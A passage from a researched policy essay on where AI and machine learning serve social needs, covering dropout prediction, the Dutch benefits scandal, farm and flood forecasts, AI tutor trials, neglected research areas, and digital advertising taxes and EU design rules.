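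The department also never told schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Warnings may work better when staff have a plan for acting on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a trial by Faria and colleagues in which an early-warning system reduced chronic absence and course failure. That system gave staff a procedure for choosing help and following it up, but it flagged students by simple signs such as poor attendance, so its success is not evidence for machine learning.

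Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, are more optimistic about prediction in government. They calculated that each of the algorithms they examined in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education would produce large benefits at no net cost to the government. Even so, they conclude that governments should develop and test more algorithms rather than immediately expand these.

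### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A mistaken prediction in Togo might give $14 a month to someone who was not among the poorest, but in the Netherlands mistakes helped to ruin families. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 it used a model trained on past claims to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials investigated those with the highest scores.

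According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model that the Dutch tax authority used to select childcare benefit claims for review gave parents without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, and officials received no explanation of why it had flagged someone. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority.

The model predicted errors, but officials often treated families as fraudsters. They could demand the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Parents lost their homes and jobs, and some had no effective way to challenge the decision. Tens of thousands of families eventually became eligible for compensation, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

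The software was only one cause. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies on suspicion, without using a model, and the harsh repayment rule came from the law and how the authority and the courts interpreted it. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent people to the investigators, but parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced the same repayment demands. Human review did little to protect families, because reviewers didn't know why the model had flagged a case and worked in an office that expected fraud.

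### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

People who receive a weather forecast still make their own decisions. Indian farmers without irrigation have to guess when the monsoon will arrive. Seeds sown too early may die in a dry spell, and sowing late shortens the growing season. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) names the planting date as one of these farmers' major decisions.

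In 2025 India's government sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages forecasting the start of the monsoon. PxD, a non-profit that sends advice to farmers' phones, designed the messages. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* explains that the forecasts used two machine-learning weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European AIFS. Scientists combined the models with statistics on past monsoons, because a forecast is useful only if it improves on what farmers already expect.

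That year the rains stopped moving north for 20 days, and the system predicted the pause, according to PxD's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*. A farmer who knew about the pause could wait to sow. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon forecast in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

There is much less evidence on how the messages affected farmers. In a smaller pilot in 2024, 90% of the farmers surveyed said the forecasts were useful for planting. After the 2025 season, India's agriculture ministry reported that roughly a third to a half of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had changed their plans. None of these surveys had a comparison group or measured harvests or income.

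The best evidence comes from an earlier experiment in about 250 villages in Telangana, described in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Burlig, Jina and colleagues gave farmers in randomly chosen villages a forecast about a month before the monsoon. Farmers planted less land if the forecast was for later rains than they had expected, and spent more on seed and other inputs if the news was good. The experiment shows that farmers act on a forecast they trust, but it used a statistical forecast from a German institute rather than the AI models of 2025.

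*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the state up to $560. If that figure comes from the same experiment, it shows the value of a good monsoon forecast, whatever method produces it. It is also the saving for the farmers who gained most, not the average.

The economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the 2025 programme, estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. This is a projection, and Kremer sits on PxD's board. The return could be that high because text messages are so cheap. If it cost five cents to reach a farmer, an average gain of $5 would amount to $100 per dollar spent. But nobody has yet measured the average gain from the 2025 messages.

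### Flood warnings

Forecasting a river's level usually requires years of measurements from that river, which many poor countries don't have. For *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), Nearing and colleagues trained a model on data from 5,680 river gauges around the world to learn how rain, soil and terrain combine to produce floods. They tested it on rivers whose measurements they had held back from training. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. Google, where most of the team worked, publishes the forecasts for free for more than 80 countries.

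Five more days of warning are valuable only if people can use them. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to thousands of households in Bangladesh when forecasts showed that the Jamuna river was about to flood. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that the programme had been unable to pay. Those that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The forecast that triggered the payments came from a conventional model, so the study shows the benefit of acting early rather than of machine learning. A better forecast would let a government act earlier or in more places. The study was not a randomised trial, so the households that weren't paid may have differed in other ways.

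### Three trials of AI tutors

An AI tutor provides the help itself, so a trial can measure its effect directly. In November, the Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that can measure such effects, up from 20 in March. Three large trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers used the company's AI tutor in half of their maths lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studies the use of Khanmigo in remedial maths sessions in Tennessee. Khanmigo is the tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy offers alongside its practice problems. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tests an assistant at the University of Maryland that uses course materials to answer questions.

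| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 secondary schools | Struggling students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Setting | Lessons led by a teacher, with students in pairs | A chat window beside practice problems | An optional tool on the course website |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
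| Measure | Maths test from an outside company | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The Sierra Leone result would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google equates it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress, a large figure mainly because students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (SD) a year. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Stronger students gained more, while a student one SD below average gained only an estimated 0.06 SD or so.

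Teachers in Sierra Leone introduced each topic, had students work on it with the tutor and then led a discussion, so students used the software because it was part of the lesson. Teachers of the comparison classes had the same training but kept their usual lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of the AI, the tablets, the work in pairs and the new lesson structure. Google ran the trial of its own product, though an outside company marked the tests without knowing which students had used the tutor.

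In Tennessee, students rarely used the AI tutor, although it was always one click away. The median student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about as large as would be expected from earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the practice problems may explain all of them. At about $15 per student per year, the programme could still be good value compared with human tutoring, which typically raises scores by about 0.3 SD but often costs several thousand dollars.

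The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. Bartanen, an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only 15% of students used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. If these students accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades must have dropped by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Perhaps having an official assistant encouraged other students to rely on chatbots elsewhere. But the trial randomly assigned only 30 instructors, 15 to each group, and chance differences in how they taught and graded could also explain much of the gap. Across all courses, including those without a matching section, the fall was 0.29 SD and only marginally significant.

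The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had the setting that guides students towards an answer turned on at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for practice or test preparation in 11%. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students, but it is a good reason not to expect much from adding a chatbot to a course website.

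A later university trial had the opposite result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated managers. On exams taken without AI, students in these classes scored 0.32 SD higher than students whose classes had to wait a term for the tools. The instructors knew which group they were in and presumably set their own exams, so the results could have been biased in favour of the tools they had built. Still, the study supports the view that AI helps more when a teacher fits it into the course.

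Getting children to use an AI tutor is probably harder than making one that teaches well. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the children left to use it alone never did, even though their schools had set time aside for it. Encouragement from adults raised use by one to four minutes a week, but this did not improve the children's reading.

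Teachers may be able to do more by assigning the work themselves. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths tutor called Goblins. Teachers in Arizona chose the problems, and a cartoon version of the teacher talked students through them. Half of about 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who did less. However, the students were not randomly assigned, so those who practised more may have been keener on maths.

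## Which uses remain underexplored, and why

AI tutoring is no longer neglected, since the number of studies that can measure its effects more than doubled between March and November 2026. Several other uses seem to get far less effort than they deserve. The table compares six candidates by the evidence that they work and the reasons companies might not pursue them.

| Candidate | Possible benefit | Evidence that it works | Who would pay | Data | Wait for results | Where work stalls |
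|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics and drugs for diseases of the poor | Millions of lives | Good in the laboratory, little in patients | Mostly governments and charities | Good for common bacteria, thin for rarer diseases | Ten years or more | Human trials and sales |
| Tuberculosis screening where it is scarce | Up to 2.2 million more diagnoses a year | Good for finding cases, mixed on cost | Governments and donors | Plentiful | Days to months | X-ray machines, staff and confirming tests |
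| Local forecasts for small farmers | Small gains for hundreds of millions of people | One good trial, of an older forecasting method | Governments | Good globally, thin locally | One season | Local measurements and delivery |
| Help in claiming public benefits | Often over $1,000 a year per household | Good for human help, little for AI | Agencies that would then pay out more | Rules are public, personal records are not | Months | Adoption by agencies |
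| Speech and text tools for neglected languages | Access to services for many millions | Good for large languages, weak for small ones | Few of the users | Scarce | Weeks | Collecting speech and text |
| Checking and combining published research | Better medicine and policy | Good for summaries, little for finding errors | Many buyers for summaries, few for checks | Papers exist, but often not the data behind them | Days to months | Getting journals to act |

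For global weather models and tuberculosis software, the neglected work is getting the tools to the people who would benefit. Building them is not neglected, since Google and the weather agencies are already improving the models and the WHO has approved six software products. Combining published research is not neglected either. Reading and writing already make up more than half of what the average scientist asks ChatGPT to do, and companies sell tools that search and summarise papers.

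### Antibiotics and drugs for diseases of the poor

Drug-resistant infections will cause 39 million deaths by 2050 without more action, according to a forecast reported by SCI (2025), a society for the chemical industry. According to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*, developers had 90 antibacterial products in human trials or awaiting approval in 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Only 15 were innovative, and only five worked against any of the bacteria the WHO considers most critical.

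Antibiotics sell badly for reasons that have little to do with their value. A patient takes one for a week or two, whereas a patient with high blood pressure takes pills for decades. Doctors also keep new antibiotics in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant to them, so the most valuable drugs may sell least. A hospital benefits from having such a drug available even when no one needs it, but usually pays only for the doses it uses.

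The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in June 2018. The drug earned less than $1 million that year, and Achaogen filed for bankruptcy the following April. Suppose a new drug prevented 1% of the forecast deaths, or about 15,000 a year. If society valued each life at only $10,000, the drug would be worth $150 million a year. Both assumptions are invented, but rich countries value a life at far more than $10,000.

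Machine learning can help find antibiotics. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a model on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against a common bacterium, then used it to search thousands of existing compounds. The search identified halicin, which cured infections in mice. But developers already have 232 antibacterial programmes that have not yet reached human trials, according to Nature (2025). It also reports that 90% of the companies involved are small and that large drug companies have been leaving the field. A better design tool would add to these early programmes, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to pay for the trials.

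Drugs for diseases such as malaria and sleeping sickness have a simpler problem: most of the patients are poor. Research on neglected diseases received $4.17 billion worldwide in 2023, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). This was nearly $650 million less than in 2018. Meta's capital spending reached $4.17 billion about every 11 days in the third quarter of 2026. Charitable funding is also precarious, because the Gates Foundation provided 83% of it, according to Impact Global Health.

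The returns on research into neglected diseases seem to be very high. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) gives an early estimate of more than $100 for every dollar invested. This average includes past successes, so the next dollar could earn much less. It also covers all kinds of research, not just machine learning. The case for spending more on these diseases is therefore strong, but the case for spending it on machine learning depends on whether a project is held up by a lack of good molecules or of money for trials.

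### Tuberculosis screening

Health services diagnosed and reported only 8.4 million of the 10.6 million people who developed tuberculosis in 2025 (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). Some of the other 2.2 million were treated but not reported, and the rest went undiagnosed. Countries and donors spent $6.6 billion on the disease, 30% of the annual target for 2027 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*).

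A large screening programme in Uganda shows roughly what it would cost to find more of these people. Staff took mobile X-ray machines to public places and health centres and used the software to choose who needed a genetic test. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening cost $4.41 per person. Only about one person in 180 tested positive, and each positive result cost $1,299.

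At that price, finding 2.2 million people would cost about $2.9 billion a year, or 43% of current spending. The true cost would probably be higher, because a programme would find the easiest cases first. If one in ten of the people it found would otherwise have died (an invented figure), each death prevented would cost about $13,000 plus treatment. This suggests screening can be good value where tuberculosis is common, though not necessarily the best use of a small health budget.

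Screening programmes can also run at scale. In Delhi's slums, health workers X-rayed 168,568 people in nine months and confirmed 877 TB cases, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). The rate was similar to Uganda's. The Delhi study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these people would soon have gone to a clinic anyway.

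Macpherson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, asked national tuberculosis programmes what stopped them from using the software. A third named cost, 31% poor infrastructure and 29% unreliable connections. A fifth had not heard of the software, and 24% said they already had enough radiologists. The survey ended in March 2022, a year after the WHO first recommended the software, so more programmes probably know about it now.

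### Forecasts, benefits and languages

A good explanation for the neglect of local forecasts for farmers is that small farmers have little money, and one who bought a forecast could share it with the whole village. Nobody has measured how much the newer AI forecasts add to harvests. A trial would take only one or two seasons and cost little compared with the programmes it could guide, so it may be the best use of additional funding.

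Data are a harder problem outside India. Africa had 37 weather radars by one count from the World Meteorological Organization's database, while Europe and the United States, which together have a similar number of people, had 636. Machine learning models partly make up for this with satellite data, but without local measurements nobody can check whether a forecast is right for a particular valley.

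Many people also miss out on money governments owe them. About one in five eligible Americans doesn't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that averages more than $2,000 a year. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, ran a randomised trial with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food aid but didn't receive it. Within nine months, 18% of those sent a letter and offered help by phone had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent only a letter and 6% of those who got neither.

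Personal help therefore works, and a language model might provide it much more cheaply. But its mistakes could make a family lose its benefits or be told to repay them. In 2024 journalists found that a chatbot run by New York City told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. An agency also has a weak incentive to adopt a good tool, because every successful claim adds to its spending. And a government that wants people to receive the money can often shorten the form or pay them automatically, without machine learning.

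Language tools are scarce mainly because the data needed to build them are scarce. People use about 7,000 languages, and Google Translate covers around 250. Many language models learn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. More than 40% of its pages are in English and only about 0.2% are in Hindi, although Hindi has some 600 million speakers. Many smaller languages have almost no written text online.

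Companies have begun to close part of this gap. In 2025 Meta released free speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages. An earlier version relied on recordings of the New Testament, which exist in over a thousand languages but contain few of the words that a farmer or a nurse needs. Speech recognition for large languages such as Hindi will probably keep improving without charity, because companies want their speakers as customers. Many speakers of very small languages also speak a larger one. The case for more effort is probably strongest for the languages in between, which have millions of speakers, many of whom can't read, and little recorded speech.

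### Checking published research

Researchers will pay for a summary that saves them a week of reading, but few will pay to find mistakes in other people's papers. Finding a mistake helps everyone who might have relied on it, while the person who finds it may get nothing except a dispute with the author.

Errors in published papers are common enough to make checking for them worthwhile. Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used the program statcheck to recalculate the statistics in psychology papers published over nearly three decades. Half of the papers contained at least one inconsistent result, and one in eight had an error that might have changed a conclusion. Statcheck follows hand-written rules, so these checks don't need machine learning. Language models could check for subtler problems, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data, but they would raise false alarms that someone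 would have to investigate.

There is still little evidence that machine learning checks research better than simpler methods do, and software can't make a journal correct a paper. Checking research is therefore a plausible area for more experiments, but the case for spending large sums on it is weaker than the case for tuberculosis screening.

### Five causes of neglect

Five causes explain most of these gaps: the users can't pay, the benefit is a public good, the data are missing, the results take years, or the institutions that would use the tool can't adopt it. Most of the gaps have more than one cause. For example, a new antibiotic can be needed by patients who can't pay, provide a public good, and take years to show results.

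Cheaper models help most with the first two causes. If a service costs less to run, poorer users may be able to afford it, and a charity can provide more of it for free. For example, EATG (2026), a patients' organisation, reported in July 2026 on agreements that cut the cost of two tuberculosis software products by up to 65% for public and charitable buyers in 138 countries.

Even so, software is only part of the cost. In Uganda, screening accounted for 64% of the cost of each positive result and genetic tests for the other 36%. Even with free X-ray machines, staff and software, each positive result would have cost about $470. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* puts the full cost of a single genetic test there at $43.90. In national surveys that Smith reports, the disease also cost 47% of affected households more than a fifth of their yearly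 income in lost earnings, travel and medical expenses.

More computing can sometimes make up for missing data. A speech model can apply what it has learned from one language to a related one, much as AlphaFold applied what it learned from known protein structures to obscure proteins. But the model still needs some recordings of the new language for training, and others for testing. More computing also can't replace rainfall measurements where nobody installed a gauge.

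Faster computers do very little to speed up slow results, such as those of drug trials. Simulation may eventually replace some of these trials, but only after researchers have compared its predictions with outcomes in many real patients.

Cheaper models do least to remove institutional obstacles. Penda's language model already costs about four cents per patient, so a free one would hardly change the clinics' decisions. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) describes the same difficulty in rural India, where health workers have to fit AI tools into routines that are already too full. A tool that saves a radiologist an hour can add an hour to a village nurse's work if the nurse has to photograph, label and upload every image.

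### Do these uses fail to pay because they don't work?

Companies sometimes ignore these uses because they have looked at them and found little value. Wisconsin's dropout predictions were accurate but seem to have done little good, and the computer-read X-rays in Malawi failed their cost-effectiveness test. But low value can't explain every case, because people may value a treatment highly and have no money to buy it. Research on neglected diseases has produced large health benefits that no company could have turned into profit.

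The usual figures on projects labelled "AI for social good" count different things, so they are of limited help in showing which uses remain underexplored. In 2018 McKinsey Global Institute's *Applying artificial intelligence for social good* collected about 160 possible uses and found real examples of about a third, mostly in small tests. By 2024 McKinsey's list had grown to about 600, and *From job placement to disaster relief* reported that organisations had deployed over 82% of them, though most were still early pilots.

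In McKinsey's *AI for social good* (2024), 72% of the experts surveyed said that most AI for social good efforts had focused on research rather than on wider use. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that report for the claim that 72% of such projects never leave research and development. The report contains no such finding, because the 72% is the share of experts who held an opinion about the field and doesn't measure how many projects failed.

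Majumdar and colleagues provide more useful evidence of their own. They interviewed 26 researchers and list 38 projects from the interviews and their own work, including anti-poaching patrols, food deliveries and vaccination in Kenya. Of these, 23 were deployed, ten were not, and the other five were still in development, had run only as a pilot or had served to argue for a policy. The sample favours success because Majumdar and colleagues chose interviewees with a record of published, collaborative work. Some of the deployed systems may also no longer be in use. None of these sources follows a representative set of projects for several years, so the share that reach lasting use is unknown.

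The interviewees mostly blamed the failures on institutional problems, such as slow legal agreements and partner charities whose staff had no time for an extra project. They have an obvious reason to blame these rather than their models. But people who worked on technology projects for poor countries before machine learning made similar complaints, which suggests that the difficulties are real and not specific to AI.

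Success is also hard to judge. *Impact Matters!* (2026) points out that many "AI for good" projects never have their effects evaluated, and Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021) admit in *Becoming Good at AI for Good* that they had difficulty measuring the impact of their own projects. Funders therefore have some reason to be sceptical of new proposals. It is sensible to fund an evaluation along with the tool, since a project without one provides no evidence about whether that scepticism is justified.

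McKinsey found that 55% of grants for AI projects related to the United Nations' development goals were for $250,000 or less, which can pay for a prototype but seldom for several years of maintenance and a trial. Only 10% of the grants, mostly from American foundations, went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. Figures for private investment in these goals can mislead. More than half of the private money for clean energy and climate action went to self-driving vehicles, which McKinsey counted because they might save energy.

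### Research that stops at the benchmark

*Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) argued that universities often didn't do the useful work that companies pass up. Researchers would slightly improve the score on a benchmark, a standard dataset used to compare results, and publish. They rarely told the biologists or doctors who had supplied the data, or asked whether the improvement mattered to them. Wagstaff looked at 148 papers with experiments from a leading conference in 2011 and found only one that interpreted its results in terms of the original problem.

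Wagstaff proposed judging the field by goals such as a life saved through a diagnosis that machine learning recommended, or $100 million saved through better decisions. Machine learning has very probably achieved both since then, but the habit Wagstaff criticized survives in parts of the field. Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, make much the same complaint about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They argue that researchers compete on old video games and simulated robots, and that solving these tasks has little practical value. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, found that researchers' usual tests leave out much of what matters when people use a model.

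Benchmarks can lead to valuable tools. The protein-structure contest that AlphaFold won did so because its score measured something biologists wanted to know. A contest to classify old X-rays is less useful if hospitals need to know which patients will come back for a second test.

The incentives have improved somewhat. Several large conferences now have special tracks for socially useful work, where reviewers give more weight to whether a system is useful. One researcher told Majumdar and colleagues that, before such tracks existed, the only way to publish fieldwork was to "smuggle it in" to a paper about a new method. This meant adding technical improvements the project didn't need.

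A doctoral student who helps a charity may spend months on engineering that leads to no papers, while classmates publish three a year. Once the student graduates, the charity may have nobody to repair the software.

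## Ways to redirect effort, and how well they work

Special conference tracks for useful work reward researchers for doing it. Governments and large funders can change incentives on a bigger scale, either by making engagement advertising less profitable or by making neglected uses cheaper and better paid. Making advertising less profitable doesn't guarantee more work on neglected uses, because an engineer who leaves advertising may go to a video game company rather than a hospital.

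### Taxing digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, propose a flat tax on a company's yearly revenue from digital adverts, starting with revenue from the United States:

tax = 50% × (advertising revenue − $500 million)

A company with $10 billion of advertising revenue would owe 50% tax on $9.5 billion of it, or $4.75 billion. Subscription income would be exempt. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly want to push companies towards subscriptions and away from advertising, which they believe rewards outrage and compulsive use. They also hope the tax would redirect innovation in the way Acemoglu recommends based on his model.

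The economist Paul Romer had earlier proposed a progressive tax on revenue, with a rate of zero on the first $5 billion and more than 70% above $60 billion. Romer worries more about the political power of the largest companies, so this schedule also rewards them for splitting up.

| US digital advertising revenue | Tax under Acemoglu and Johnson | Tax under Romer |
|---|---|---|
| One company with $5bn | $2.25bn | None |
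| One company with $60bn | $29.75bn | About $22bn |
| Two companies with $30bn each | $29.5bn in total | About $10bn in total |

Splitting the $60 billion company in half would cut its tax bill by about $12 billion a year under Romer's schedule, but by only $0.25 billion under the flat tax. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this weaker incentive to split because they expect that a broken-up Meta would do the same harm if its parts kept the same business model.

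Both proposals tax revenue rather than profit because companies can shift profits on paper to countries with low taxes. A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit than its rate suggests. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* gives the example of a company with $15 of profit on $100 of revenue, for which a 3% tax takes a fifth of the profit. In the third quarter of 2026, half of Meta's worldwide advertising revenue was $31.5 billion, more than the $22.9 billion it would have earned in operating income without its settlement charge. If other countries copied the 50% rate, Meta would have to raise prices, cut costs or change its business.

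A company facing the tax might well switch from advertising to subscriptions. In the simulated Facebook described earlier, advertising was barely more profitable than a subscription, so a much lower tax could be enough to prompt the switch. But users as a group were better off with adverts in that simulation, which held the quality of the feed constant. The case for the tax therefore depends on subscriptions leading to better feeds, and no experiment has tested this. A subscription company could keep ranking posts by engagement if heavy users were more likely to renew.

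The tax is also poorly targeted, because it would fall as heavily on search adverts as on adverts in a feed, even though a search engine can earn money without holding anyone's attention for long.

### Maryland's tax in court

Maryland passed the first US tax on digital advertising in 2021. According to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026), companies with more than $100 million in global revenue paid 2.5% of what they earned from adverts shown in the state, and those with $15 billion or more paid 10%. The state expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year for its schools. ITEP, a research group that supports such taxes, reports that it had raised $418 million by October 2025, or roughly $110 million a year.

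Companies challenged the law in several courts. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Maryland could not ban them from telling customers on their bills about the tax, because the ban restricted free speech. In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down the whole tax and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV. The court found that digital adverts are not very different from print adverts and billboards, so taxing only the digital ones breaks a federal law against discriminatory internet taxes. It also objected that the rate depended on a company's global revenue. Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026).

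Washington State has tried to avoid these problems by charging every company the same rate, but it exempts newspapers, billboards and broadcasters, so the discrimination argument could still succeed there. Hawaii and New Mexico have taxed advertising of all kinds for decades without controversy. The law on internet taxes binds only states and local governments, so it would not apply to a federal tax.

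Chicago instead charges social media companies 50 cents a month for each active user to pay for mental health services. The charge gives a company no reason to make its product less absorbing, because it owes the same amount however long each user spends on it.

### Who pays advertising taxes

Several European countries have digital services taxes, usually 2–5% of revenue from large platforms. Adegbola's *Meta is passing Europe's digital taxes directly to advertisers* reports that Meta adds a matching fee to advertisers' bills in six countries. An advertiser who buys $100 of adverts shown to people in Italy pays $103. Google and Amazon charge similar fees.

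Adding a fee to advertisers' bills to cover the tax doesn't determine who bears the cost. An advertiser who will pay at most $100 in total may respond to a 3% fee by bidding about $97. If all advertisers do this, the auction price falls and Meta bears most of the tax. If they don't lower their bids, they bear it themselves and may raise their own prices.

The best evidence on who bears such a tax comes from online shopping rather than advertising. *Navigating the Amazon* (Muddasani and Langenmayr, 2025) found that Amazon raised the fees it charges sellers by about half the amount of the tax, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. Consumers would probably bear some of an advertising tax too.

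Taxes this small have not visibly changed the business. Britain's 2% tax raised £380 million in 2021–22 and £808 million in 2024–25, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). Spending on online adverts grew considerably over the same years, though according to the review it might have grown faster without the tax. We can't tell from these figures what a 50% tax would do.

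Foreign governments also face retaliation from Washington. Canada dropped a planned 3% tax after President Trump said he would end trade talks over it.

### Why an advertising tax does not fund medicine

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon sold about $250 billion of advertising in the United States in 2025. If nothing else changed, Acemoglu and Johnson's tax would raise about $124 billion a year from them, 30 times what the world spends on research into neglected diseases. But the money would go to the US Treasury, and neither proposal reserves any of it for research, so Congress could spend it on anything.

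The tax would also raise less money the better it worked. If these companies moved 90% of their advertising business to subscriptions, the tax would raise only about $12 billion. A drug programme that needs steady funding for 15 years should not depend on a source that the government is trying to eliminate.

An advertising tax would not give hospitals more money. Some engineers would move when advertising salaries fell, but mostly to whichever employer paid best, such as a company that sells AI to law firms. In Acemoglu's formula, the tax reduces the private return on advertising technology without changing what inventors earn from the alternative. It could also reduce open research if companies cut the laboratories that advertising profits fund.

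### European rules on design

The European Union has mostly tried to change the products themselves. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easy to find and to stop its apps from switching people back to the profiled feed.

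In the 2020 election trials, a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but didn't change their political attitudes. The trials assigned the feed to participants, so a rule that only requires platforms to offer it as a choice will affect fewer people.

The European Commission is also using the act against addictive design. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling and other features break the law, which TikTok called "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of the yearly revenue of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says ByteDance reportedly hoped to make $186 billion in revenue in 2025. If it did, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed as well, after another preliminary finding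 that the feed has a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. Companies would have to let people turn off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then cover a trick that keeps someone scrolling even if they never buy anything.

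The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after it became law. A companion regulation would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The biggest dispute is about defaults. The Commission considered requiring companies to leave addictive features off until a user turned them on, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt the companies' business models. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the off switch to end up like cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. The draft does forbid designs that undermine its rules, so regulators could act against a hidden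 switch.

An off switch can help people who want to use it, as the daily limits did in the digital addiction experiment. But those limits were hard to lift on impulse, so a switch that people can reverse in two taps would probably help less.

The Commission's preferred plan also included a ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities. This ban came closest to addressing the harm in the model of naive users, in which a platform profits from misleading them. The published proposal contains only narrower bans, such as one on using profiles to target people the advertiser knows are children.

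These rules could make better engagement prediction less profitable, as a tax would, but they would not fund anything else. Unlike under Australia's minimum age, people would keep their accounts, so the rules' effects could show which features do harm.

### Paying for results that markets neglect

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard if someone manages to make it. The sponsor pays nothing for failure. A company decides whether to try by estimating:

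expected profit = chance of success × (price − production cost) × units sold − development cost

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company would have to spend $300 million to develop a vaccine, with a 50% chance of success. Poor countries can pay $2 a dose, which only covers the cost of making it, so the company expects to lose $300 million. If donors promise an extra $5 for each of the first 200 million doses, the company's expected profit is 0.5 × $1 billion − $300 million = $200 million.

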